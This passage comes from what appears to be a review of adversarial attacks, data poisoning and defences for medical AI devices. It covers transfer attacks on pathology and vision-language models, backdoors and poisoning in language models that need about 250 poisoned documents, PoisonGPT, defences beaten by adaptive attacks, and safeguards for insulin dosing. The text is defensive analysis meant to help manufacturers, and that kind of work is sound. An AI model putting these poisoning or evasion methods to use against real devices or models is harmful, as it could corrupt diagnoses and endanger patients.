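The two pathology studies may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues allowed much larger changes. Their pattern could alter a pixel by up to 20 brightness levels, presumably out of 255, or about 8 percent. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' three main attack strengths seem to have stopped at 0.15 percent. When they tried about 10 percent, the noise-based attacks fooled their transformer more than half the time too. Transformers may well be harder to fool with very small changes but still fail under larger ones that a pathologist would probably miss. Wang and colleagues describe their altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

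Blurring the images removed most of the effect, but it also removed detail that a pathologist needs. The team then redesigned the pattern to account for the blur and got past the defence.

The attack did less damage to SlideChat, a complete system that answers questions about a whole slide by combining information from many patches. Its average accuracy fell only from 54 to 49 percent, even though the team had designed the noise against SlideChat's own image-reading component. Accuracy fell further, from 79 to 61 percent, on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of treatment.

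These results suggest that Bortsova and colleagues' warning about ImageNet also applies to public pathology foundation models. A pathology company can now start from one of several public models pretrained on tissue images, and an attacker can download the same ones. Wang and colleagues left the foundation models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. Retraining the whole network would make it less like the public version, so the attack might transfer less well.

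### Models that read images and write text

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, have similar weaknesses. One reason is that many private systems represent images and text in much the same way as public medical models such as PMC-CLIP, according to *Medusa* (2025), a study of attacks on medical systems that look up reference material before answering. An attacker can design a change that works on several public models at once, making it more likely to work on a private one.

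Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, tested this approach on 1,000 medical images. Their substitutes were four versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions. They altered only the background of each image, not the area important for diagnosis. They aimed to draw the target model's attention away from the disease and produce a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

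A language model then scored each attack, with higher scores for more successful deceptions. The average was 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, two open general-purpose models, and a little under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model that newer versions have since replaced. The two specialised medical models scored 0.68 and 0.39, so medical training did not reliably protect them. The attack also depended on fairly large changes, up to 6 percent of the brightness range. At a quarter of that strength, the score for Qwen2.5-VL fell to 0.43.

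The judge graded the quality of each deception, so a score of 0.79 does not mean that 79 percent of patients would have received a wrong diagnosis. The targets were models, not authorised devices. The study is still relevant to a manufacturer that plans to build a product on one of these models, because it shows that an attacker can prepare without access to the product or knowledge of its design.

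### Where poisoned data can enter

Unlike transfer attacks, data poisoning begins before the model exists. A manufacturer's exposure to poisoning depends on where the training data comes from.

A manufacturer that collects its own data knows who supplied and labelled it, but still has to trust those people. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insider with access to a hospital's PACS who adds 250 to 300 altered images to a collection of a million. The manufacturer later retrains its pneumonia detector on the collection, and the new version misses the disease in certain groups of patients. Regular retraining helps a model keep up with new scanners and patients, but it also gives an insider repeated opportunities to tamper with the data. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by recording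 the origin of every image and reviewing new data before training on it.

Pooling data from many hospitals gives a model more varied patients, but it also means the maker must trust more people. Suppose that 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 images and someone at one hospital poisons 250. The poisoned images make up 0.025 percent of the pool but 1.25 percent of that hospital's contribution. A reviewer would therefore have a much better chance of finding something wrong by checking each hospital's images before combining them.

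Such a check is harder in federated learning, where each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. This protects patients' privacy but prevents the manufacturer from looking at the images. The manufacturer can discard or limit updates that differ too much from the rest, but Abtahi and colleagues warn that a careful attacker could keep a harmful update within the normal range.

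Buying or downloading a general-purpose model saves the manufacturer the most work but gives it the least information about the model. The manufacturer may have no record of the original training data, and a backdoor in the model could pass into every product built on it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, whose creators edited the open language model GPT-J to spread misinformation and posted it on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) found that a false medical fact planted in a language model can also affect its answers to related questions.

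A digital signature from the original publisher would help a buyer detect an altered copy like PoisonGPT, but not a model that the publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because that model's signature would be genuine.

A company can also introduce a backdoor while adapting a clean model. Developers can adapt a vision-language model with little computation by leaving it unchanged and training only a short prompt, a set of numbers that steers it towards a task. *BAPLe++* (2026) studied backdoors introduced through such prompts, using four medical foundation models and six sets of chest X-rays and tissue images. Its defence, DePLe, weakened the backdoors more consistently than simple changes to the input image did, and largely preserved accuracy on clean images. A manufacturer should therefore check any adaptation it buys from a contractor, even if it trusts the base model.

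### Experiments on poisoned language models

The best-known medical experiment is by Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where some of them work, the team added false medical articles to the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. They wanted to know whether a model trained on the altered dataset would repeat the misinformation, and whether ordinary tests would reveal the problem.

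Researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful output by 4.8 percent, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a manufacturer that relied on those benchmarks to choose a base model would have missed the problem.

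The team also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the filter caught 91.9 percent of harmful answers and that 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a filter can work with any language model, but it needs a database that covers the subject, and it might not help with a model that reads scans.

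Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger training sets dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They were from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

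The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents in the training data but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later and cheaper stage in which a company adapts an existing model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This stage may matter more to device makers, which are more likely to fine-tune a language model than to train one from scratch.

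Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage survive the safety training that commercial models normally receive. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that changes one diagnosis but leaves the rest of a report convincing might need more examples.

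### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

It matters a great deal whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the training data. Earlier work on language models often assumed a share, such as 0.1 percent. The table compares that assumption with a fixed requirement of 250 samples.

| Size of training set | Samples needed at 0.1 percent | 250 samples as a share of the set |
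|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.025% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.00025% |

A manufacturer can make poisoning harder by collecting more data if attackers need to corrupt a fixed share of it. If they need a fixed number of samples, more data makes the bad samples harder to find and probably brings in more suppliers who could add them. For a small dataset, however, a fixed number is more reassuring, because an attacker would have to corrupt one in every 40 samples in a set of 10,000, and a manual review might well find them.

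The fixed number is plausible for backdoors because clean samples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo its effect. Alber and colleagues' attack used no trigger, and its false articles about vaccines had to compete with true ones in the same dataset. If that dataset were ten times larger, with ten times as many accurate articles, 2,000 false ones might have less influence. Souly and colleagues' result therefore does not show that 2,000 articles would be enough however large the dataset.

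Abtahi and colleagues apply the fixed-number finding to healthcare in general. They reviewed 41 security studies, without running new experiments, and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI regardless of dataset size. The success rates they give for convolutional networks, 70 to 95 percent, come largely from benchmarks of everyday images, with some medical datasets. They also list results from ordinary language tasks under clinical documentation and diagnosis.

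Abtahi and colleagues present the paper's eight attack scenarios as hypothetical and rate their confidence in each as medium or low. In one low-confidence scenario, 200 to 500 recruits attend medical appointments with scripted histories so that false records enter later training data. The estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning is also expert judgement. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests for poisoning before approval. Their analysis is a reasonable guide to where a manufacturer should look for poisoned data, but weak evidence that 250 poisoned X-rays would corrupt a particular product.

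### How much the device reveals with each answer

An attacker who can submit inputs to a product in use may learn from its outputs. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, distinguishes access to a model's predictions, which may include confidence scores, from access to its explanations. The manufacturer decides how much of each to provide.

Suppose a skin cancer detector returns only "benign" or "suspicious". An attacker who alters an image slightly and still gets "suspicious" has learned little. If the detector also reports that its confidence fell from 91 to 88 percent, the attacker knows the change helped and can build on it. An explanation may reveal still more. Many imaging products could show a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, which would tell an attacker where to focus further changes. Some explanation methods calculate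 how each pixel affects the score, which is the same information a white-box attacker relies on.

Detailed output also makes a model easier to copy. Take a simple risk calculator that combines ten measurements into a probability *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

A rival must find 11 unknown numbers, the ten weights and the constant *b*. If the calculator returns exact probabilities, each query gives one equation, so 11 suitable queries are enough to recover the formula. If it rounds to the nearest percent, the rival gets only approximate values and needs more queries. If it returns only "high risk" or "low risk", each answer shows only which side of a threshold the patient is on. A deep network has millions of parameters and no such simple solution, but scores still give the rival more information for training a copy than labels do.

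An attacker may not need patient records to copy a model. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues that replicated a medical vision-language model using ordinary public images. A good copy can also serve as the substitute in a transfer attack.

Withholding detail can deprive clinicians of useful information. A radiologist may reasonably treat a finding with 51 percent confidence differently from one with 99 percent, and a heat map can show that the model relied on a label on the film instead of the lung. One compromise is to show scores and explanations to clinicians who have signed in, and to return only broad risk bands through any interface that outside software can query. The manufacturer could also limit the number of queries from each account. These measures would slow outside attackers more than dishonest clinic staff, who would see the full output anyway. They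 would do nothing against a transfer attack from a public model, which needs no queries.

### Keeping the design secret

A manufacturer might also keep its choice of model and training data secret. For products at serious risk of attack, Bortsova and colleagues recommend not disclosing the architecture, whether the network was pretrained, or the names of any public datasets used.

In their experiments, a pretrained eye model still scored 0.80 when the attacker's substitute had the same architecture but started from random weights, compared with 0.00 when the substitute was pretrained too. Hiding the pretraining from attackers would therefore have protected the product very well, but pretraining is so common that most attackers would guess it. An attacker who can submit many altered images can also try several popular architectures in turn, or design one alteration that works on all of them.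 The attacks by Wang and Ghosh and their colleagues worked without any details of the target models.

Private training images give more durable protection because an attacker can't guess them. Patient confidentiality usually requires a company to protect such images anyway. But the attacked eye model's score still fell from 0.86 to 0.66 when the attacker's substitute model had a different architecture and was trained on images from different patients.

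Secrecy also makes independent testing harder. Without the parameters, outside researchers cannot run white-box attacks to test the worst case. Elnawawy and colleagues, for instance, had to test their glucose attack on a substitute because the commercial model was confidential. Researchers who have to guess at the design may miss real weaknesses or report ones the product doesn't have.

Hospitals are also worse off when they do not know which foundation models their devices contain. If researchers found a backdoor in a widely used model, these hospitals could not tell which devices to stop using until each manufacturer disclosed whether its devices contained that model.

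Bortsova and colleagues want companies to publish how they evaluated a product and on what data, because outsiders otherwise can't judge whether it is safe. A manufacturer could go further by naming the base model to its customers and giving testers the parameters under a confidentiality agreement, while keeping the training images private. Naming a popular base model would probably save an attacker only a little guesswork, since there are few likely candidates. A company that had built an unusual model from scratch would have a better reason to keep its architecture secret.

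## Training models to resist manipulated inputs

A manufacturer that builds on a popular public model must assume that attackers can obtain a similar one. The manufacturer can still try to make its own version harder to fool, or add software that detects manipulated inputs. Most of these defences reduce accuracy or slow the device, and several that looked excellent when first published failed once someone designed an attack against them.

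### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters to make its errors on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same with the most damaging version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

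*x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *θ* the model's parameters. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as brightening or darkening any pixel by up to 1 percent. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The inner part finds the allowed change *δ* that raises the loss most for a given image. E is the average of these highest losses over all images, and the outer part searches for the parameters that make it smallest.

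Suppose a developer is training a model on mammograms, one of which shows a tumour. The computer works out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss, moves the pixel slightly in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It usually repeats this seven to ten times, because the most harmful direction shifts as the image changes. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model is more likely to find the tumour in the altered image. This changes the model slightly, so the computer has to search for new alterations at the next step.

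In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) estimated that training with this search takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and they tried fewer settings on some datasets to save time. The manufacturer needs to do this extra computation only once, since the finished model runs no more slowly than an ordinary one of the same size. However, Mądry and colleagues found that a model needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images, and a larger model takes more computation to run.

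The search also finds a strong attack but doesn't prove that it is the worst one. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images, the attacks it found were all about equally harmful. They concluded that other attacks of the same general type would probably do little better.

### The loss of accuracy

Mouton and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy using five public medical image datasets. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels (1.6 percent), then tested the trained models with a standard collection of strong attacks. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

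| Images | Adversarially trained model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Organs in CT scans | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

The training helped a great deal, since ordinary models scored almost zero under the same attacks. But it lowered scores on unaltered inputs by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets. An ordinary model scored 88.6 percent on unaltered tissue samples and 82.9 percent on unaltered retinal scans, in each case more than ten points higher than a model trained to resist attacks.

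The same study's explanation is that models pick up faint patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a tiny change can reverse. To show this, the researchers altered each training image so that a model classified it as a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set would look like the original images with incorrect labels. A new model trained only on this set still classified 59 percent of genuine tissue samples correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing, so it must have learned from the faint patterns. Adversarial training discourages a model from using these patterns, so it loses whatever real information they carried.

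These images were only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a clinical scan, and the models had no pretraining, so the loss may be smaller for a real product. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used larger images and found no loss of accuracy on 6,432 chest X-rays, but accuracy fell on lung ultrasound. On mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, adversarial training alone helped little, adding no more than 5 points of accuracy under most attack strengths. The team chose a different attack limit for each dataset (2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound), so the three results are hard to compare with each other or with those of Mouton's team.

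The results in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, are less encouraging. It reports that image changes of 0.4 percent cut the accuracy of undefended models to 25.6 percent on CT, 23.9 percent on mammography and 6.4 percent on MRI, and that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance.

A robustness figure also means little without the strength of the attack, because a manufacturer could honestly advertise very different accuracy figures for the same model. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a model trained against a range of attacks classified 92 percent of unaltered everyday photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 86 percent when an attacker could change each pixel by one level in 255, 67 percent at four levels and 43 percent at eight.

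### What a small loss means for patients

Suppose 1,000 patients with symptoms have a scan and 100 of them have the disease. An ordinary model with a sensitivity of 90 percent flags 90 of those 100. If adversarial training lowers sensitivity to 87 percent, the device misses three more patients, though a doctor who also reads the scans may catch some of them. In a screening programme where only 6 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same loss means one more missed case for roughly every 5,600 people screened. A similar fall in specificity, the share of healthy people the device correctly clears, would matter more there because it would cause about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 people.

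The manufacturer has to set this against the harm from attacks. Suppose also that attackers manipulate some images to hide disease, that the ordinary model misses all of these cases, and that the robust model still catches 70 percent. If *q* is the share of diseased patients whose images someone has manipulated, the two models find equally many cases when:

0.90(1 − *q*) = 0.87(1 − *q*) + 0.70*q*

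This gives *q* = 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 percent. If fewer than one image in 25 is manipulated, the ordinary model finds more disease. Nobody has confirmed such an attack on a patient, so on these invented but plausible numbers, adversarial training would do more harm than good. This conclusion changes if the training doesn't reduce accuracy, as in the chest X-ray experiment, or if attackers have unusually easy access to a product.

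### Certified smoothing

Adversarial training can fail against an attack that nobody has thought of. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The device makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to mask it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest version of this guarantee for Gaussian noise.

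The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than a radius *R*:

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel.
- *p*A is the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a noisy copy.
- *p*B is the probability that it gives the second most common answer.
- Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which a share *p* of the values lie.
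- *R* is a distance, which one calculates by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

The device can't determine the two probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from the copies, using a conservatively low value for *p*A and a conservatively high one for *p*B.

Suppose a greyscale image has 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. If *σ* is 0.25, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over all 50,176 pixels changes each one by 0.32/224, or about 0.0014, which is 0.36 of a grey level on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change a single pixel by about 82 levels, or 100 pixels by about 8 levels each.

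This is a very small allowance. Bortsova and colleagues' transfer attacks could change every pixel by 1 percent, a distance of up to 2.24 on an image of this size, or seven times the guaranteed radius. Even brightening the whole image by one grey level gives a distance of 0.88, which is outside the guarantee.

More noise extends the radius but hides detail. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet's everyday photographs:

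| Noise *σ* | Correct on unaltered images | Radius tested | Correct and guaranteed at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The developer normally has to train the model on noisy images too, because a model that has seen only clean ones may not recognise the noisy copies. Smoothing also takes time. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the software gave no answer for 12 percent of images. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1 percent. A radiology department could perhaps wait two minutes for a certified CT result, but that delay is too long for a device that marks lesions in live endoscopy video.

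Newer methods are faster. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replaced most of the repeated classification with a calculation on the model's output probabilities. This made processing each image nearly ten times faster, and up to 494 times faster on two small, cheap computers that might fit inside a portable device. It also removed the need to train on noise. The experiments used everyday photographs, so it isn't clear how well the method would preserve fine detail in a scan.

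The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, but it has a small statistical chance of being wrong, which Cohen's team set at 0.1 percent. It ensures only that the answer will not change, so if the model misses a tumour in the original scan, it will miss it in the altered scan too. A change slightly smaller than *R* may also be enough to make the device decline to answer.

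The guarantee does not cover much of what an attacker might do to a medical device. *Position* (2025) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security". Erasing a tumour from a CT scan, or replacing the scan with another patient's, changes the input far too much for the guarantee to apply. The guarantee also gives no protection against a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the certified answer may be the one the backdoor produces.

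Research on certification in medicine is at an early stage. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. *CalCErt* (2026) tries to certify that a model's confidence scores remain reliable under attack, a problem it describes as previously unexplored in medical imaging. Such a guarantee would help a radiologist who relies on the score, since an attacker could alter it without changing the diagnosis.

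### Detectors and ensembles

A detector is designed to recognise manipulated inputs before anyone acts on the result, without changing the diagnostic model. Some detectors look for unusual activity inside the model, and others check whether its answer changes when they alter the image. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, in the hope that an attacker can't fool them all at once.

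Early results on detecting manipulated medical images were strong. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), four detectors separated manipulated from genuine retinal photographs with AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00. But the attacks were designed to fool only the diagnostic model, not the detectors.

A fair test of a defence needs an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. This is realistic for medical devices because a manufacturer must settle on a design before selling it, and an attacker can then buy the product and study it for years.

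Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, rebuilt five published medical defences and attacked them in this way. The table shows the defences' accuracy in classification tasks.

| Defence and images | Unaltered images | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble, CT slices | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
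| Noise remover, chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Modified network layers, chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training and detector, chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training and detector, retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The researchers beat the first detector by searching for changes that fooled both the diagnostic model and a simplified copy of the detector at once. The ensemble was no harder to beat, even though its training had included adversarial examples. They computed a harmful change for each model separately, and the average of those changes fooled every model in it. Adversarial training therefore doesn't help much if the training attacks are weak.

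The team used different networks from the originals for two of the defences, the ensemble and the modified layers, because it could not get good results with the published designs. The modified layers reduced the chest X-ray model's performance under the original attack from 62.3 to 50 percent, which suggests that the team's version may not have matched the published defence. The results for the first detector are more convincing because the rebuilt version performed well until the attack changed.

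Designers can test their own defences and still miss the attack that breaks them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences, all by designers who had tried to test them adaptively. *Medical Aegis* (2021) describes itself as the first medical defence to withstand strong adaptive attacks, but its own designers ran the tests. A manufacturer would do better to have a defence tested by people who did not build it.

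Language models are starting to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr's team thought impossible because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without human help. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 13 percent of the real defences, and one using a stronger model broke 21 percent. Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so current ones would probably break more. Automation makes it cheaper for both manufacturers and attackers to test defences.

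Researchers still publish medical detectors without an adaptive test. For example, the detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) adds a little random noise to an image and flags the image if the model's answer changes too much. The noise is meant to disrupt an attacker's carefully arranged pattern but have little effect on a genuine scan. The researchers tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using three types of model with accuracies of 89 to 99 percent on unaltered images. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 1 percent. The detector caught 94.8 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of clean images.

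Those figures leave out failed attacks and images that the model had misread from the start. When the researchers included both in a test of one model on chest X-rays, detection fell to 86.1 percent. They argue that an attack that survives noise would be hard to create, and conclude that hospitals could use such models "without fear of data falsification by adversarial attacks". That conclusion is much too strong. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed model, which relies on considerably stronger noise, and succeeded with some changes larger than the guaranteed radius. An informed attacker could probably do something similar against this defense.

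The false alarms would also be a problem in a clinic. If one image in 10,000 were manipulated, a detector with these error rates would raise about 300 false alarms for each real attack it caught.

Detectors can also check inputs other than images. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) adds one to an insulin-dosing system to catch false glucose readings like those Elnawawy and colleagues generated. A false reading often has to differ from the true one by 50 mg/dL or more to change the dose, so a detector is more likely to catch it than a change of one grey level in an image.

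### Whether pixel attacks deserve the effort

Researchers disagree about how much of this training manufacturers should do. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson and Kohane, 2018) argued that medicine might be uniquely exposed because so much money depends on diagnoses and hospitals' technical defences are weak. The paper reported white-box and black-box attacks that fooled models in three clinical fields. It based its argument on motive and feasibility rather than recorded attacks.

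Levy and colleagues accept that the attacks are feasible but recommend spending on encryption, regular updates and digital signatures instead of detectors. An attacker normally needs access to an image to change its pixels, and the hospital controls the image from the scanner to the screen. These measures would also stop cruder tampering, such as Mirsky and colleagues' fake tumours. An attacker who can insert a convincing tumour has little reason to add invisible noise that fools only the model.

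Healthcare workers also seem more worried about ordinary failures. When Chang and colleagues surveyed 106 of them in the United States, their most common concern was inaccurate results caused by poor data. They also worried about privacy breaches and service outages. Still, they thought it quite feasible for cybercriminals to alter the data a model receives, rating this 5.18 on what appears to be a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for patients doing the same. The respondents came from an online survey panel and fewer than 1 percent were IT administrators, so their answers are better evidence of what staff notice at work than of what attackers can do.

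The main argument for worst-case tests is that a model that depends on fragile patterns may also fail after ordinary changes, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or compresses its images. Mouton and colleagues tested their models on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and compression. On retinal scans, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped to 27.7 percent, while the adversarially trained one scored 60.9 percent. On tissue samples, the figures were 24.9 and 45.8 percent. If such changes are common where a device is used, adversarial training could find more disease than it misses, even without an attacker.

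Other results weaken this argument. On chest X-rays, the ordinary model performed better under these everyday changes than the adversarially trained one, although it failed almost completely under attack. A poor result in a worst-case test therefore doesn't reliably predict poor performance in the clinic. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training alone left models sensitive to changes in contrast, whereas training on images with altered contrast helped. Mouton's team did not try this simpler method, which might have closed much of the gap. When Martínez-Martínez's team combined the two methods, their models handled both attacks and contrast changes well on X-rays and mammograms, with some loss of accuracy on ultrasound.

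Many developers have not done even the simpler tests. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, in which fewer than 6 percent tested the model on data from outside its original source. For most imaging devices, it seems sensible to start by testing the model on scans from other hospitals and under ordinary changes in image quality, and by protecting images in transit and storage. Adversarial training is easier to justify when the person supplying the image may be the attacker, such as a clinic that profits from a false diagnosis, because signatures offer no protection in that case. The manufacturer of a device facing this risk could first run an adaptive attack on the finished model, which takes far less computing than retraining it, and then decide whether the robustness gained from adversarial training would justify the missed diagnoses.

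## Limits, fallbacks and repairs when the model is wrong

Even a well-defended model will sometimes give a dangerous answer, either because an attack has fooled it or because it worked correctly on false data. Manufacturers can limit the harm with safeguards and plan how to repair a model that turns out to be flawed. These safeguards also help with ordinary faults, which are much more common than attacks. For automated insulin delivery, *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) counts a little over 14 vulnerability reports in a decade, compared with 2.73 million adverse event reports, though not every adverse event involves a fault.

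### Five safeguards against a false reading of 250

In the earlier worked example, a patient with a true glucose of 100 mg/dL needs no insulin. An attacker changes the reading to 250, and the dosing rule computes 2.8 units, enough to lower glucose by 140 mg/dL.

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on the dose. A cap of 0.5 units per dose would lower this patient's glucose only to about 75. But if the system can dose every five minutes, an attacker who holds the reading at 250 could still make it deliver 3 units in half an hour. The limit must therefore cover several hours and count the insulin still active in the body. Such a limit also delays treatment for a patient whose glucose really is 250 and who needs all 2.8 units.

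A rate-of-change check rejects readings that change faster than glucose can. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues use an upper limit of 3 mg/dL, presumably per minute, to keep their software's predictions realistic, and the same limit could screen incoming readings. A jump from 100 to 250 mg/dL in five minutes is 30 mg/dL per minute, so the device would reject it. But an attacker who made each five-minute reading 14 mg/dL higher than the last would stay within the limit and reach 250 in under an hour. The check is also little use for an app like d-Nav if the patient enters only a few meter readings a day, because glucose can rise by 150 mg/dL over several hours.

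A second sensor catches the slow rise too. If a finger-prick meter shows 100 while the continuous monitor shows 250, the device can refuse to dose. This works only if the patient tests in time and the attacker doesn't control a phone that both readings pass through.

A device can also fall back on a simple rule-based controller. This corrects the error when a learned model misjudges an accurate reading, but not when the reading itself is false. The dosing rule in the example is itself a simple controller, and it computed 2.8 units from a false reading.

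Finally, an alarm can warn the patient that their glucose is heading too low. If the attacker alters only one reading, the next true readings show the fall and the patient can eat sugar. But if the attacker keeps sending 250, an alarm that relies on the same readings won't sound.

| Safeguard | Sudden jump to 250 | Rise to 250 over an hour | Faulty model, true readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limit over several hours | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm |
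| Rate-of-change check | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Second, separate sensor | Stops it if the patient tests | Stops it if the patient tests | Misses it |
| Simple fallback controller | Misses it | Misses it | Corrects it |
| Low-glucose alarm | Warns once true readings return | Warns once true readings return | Warns |

The manufacturer must also decide what the device does after it rejects a reading. Too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days, so pausing the pump is usually the safer response at first. But the pause can't last, and an attacker could trigger the check to keep the pump off.

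### A simple controller around a learned one

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024) presents an insulin delivery system that is meant to stay safe even if the patient installs a malicious model. Every five minutes, a learned model and a simple controller each compute how much insulin to deliver. The simple controller reacts only to measured glucose and insulin already given, while the learned model can act early, for example when it predicts a meal. The software lets the learned model's total over the past three hours exceed the simple controller's by at most three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin, the steady supply a person needs even without eating. If the predicted meal never comes, glucose produced by the body should use up the excess over the next three hours.

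A test of this limit used 21 simulated patients and a model that requested ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was too low all the time, which would have killed them. With it, they spent an average of 78 percent of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 88 percent for the correct model without a limit. That average doesn't show how much of the remaining time was below 70 and how much was above 180, although the study's goal was to keep time below 70 under 4 percent. When the model was correct, adding the limit reduced time in range by less than two percentage points.

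The design would not stop the false reading of 250, because the team assumed the glucose sensor's readings were correct. Both controllers would calculate insulin doses from that reading, so the difference between them would stay small. The limit is also fairly loose. A patient who needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour could receive 3 units early, more than the 2.8 in the example.

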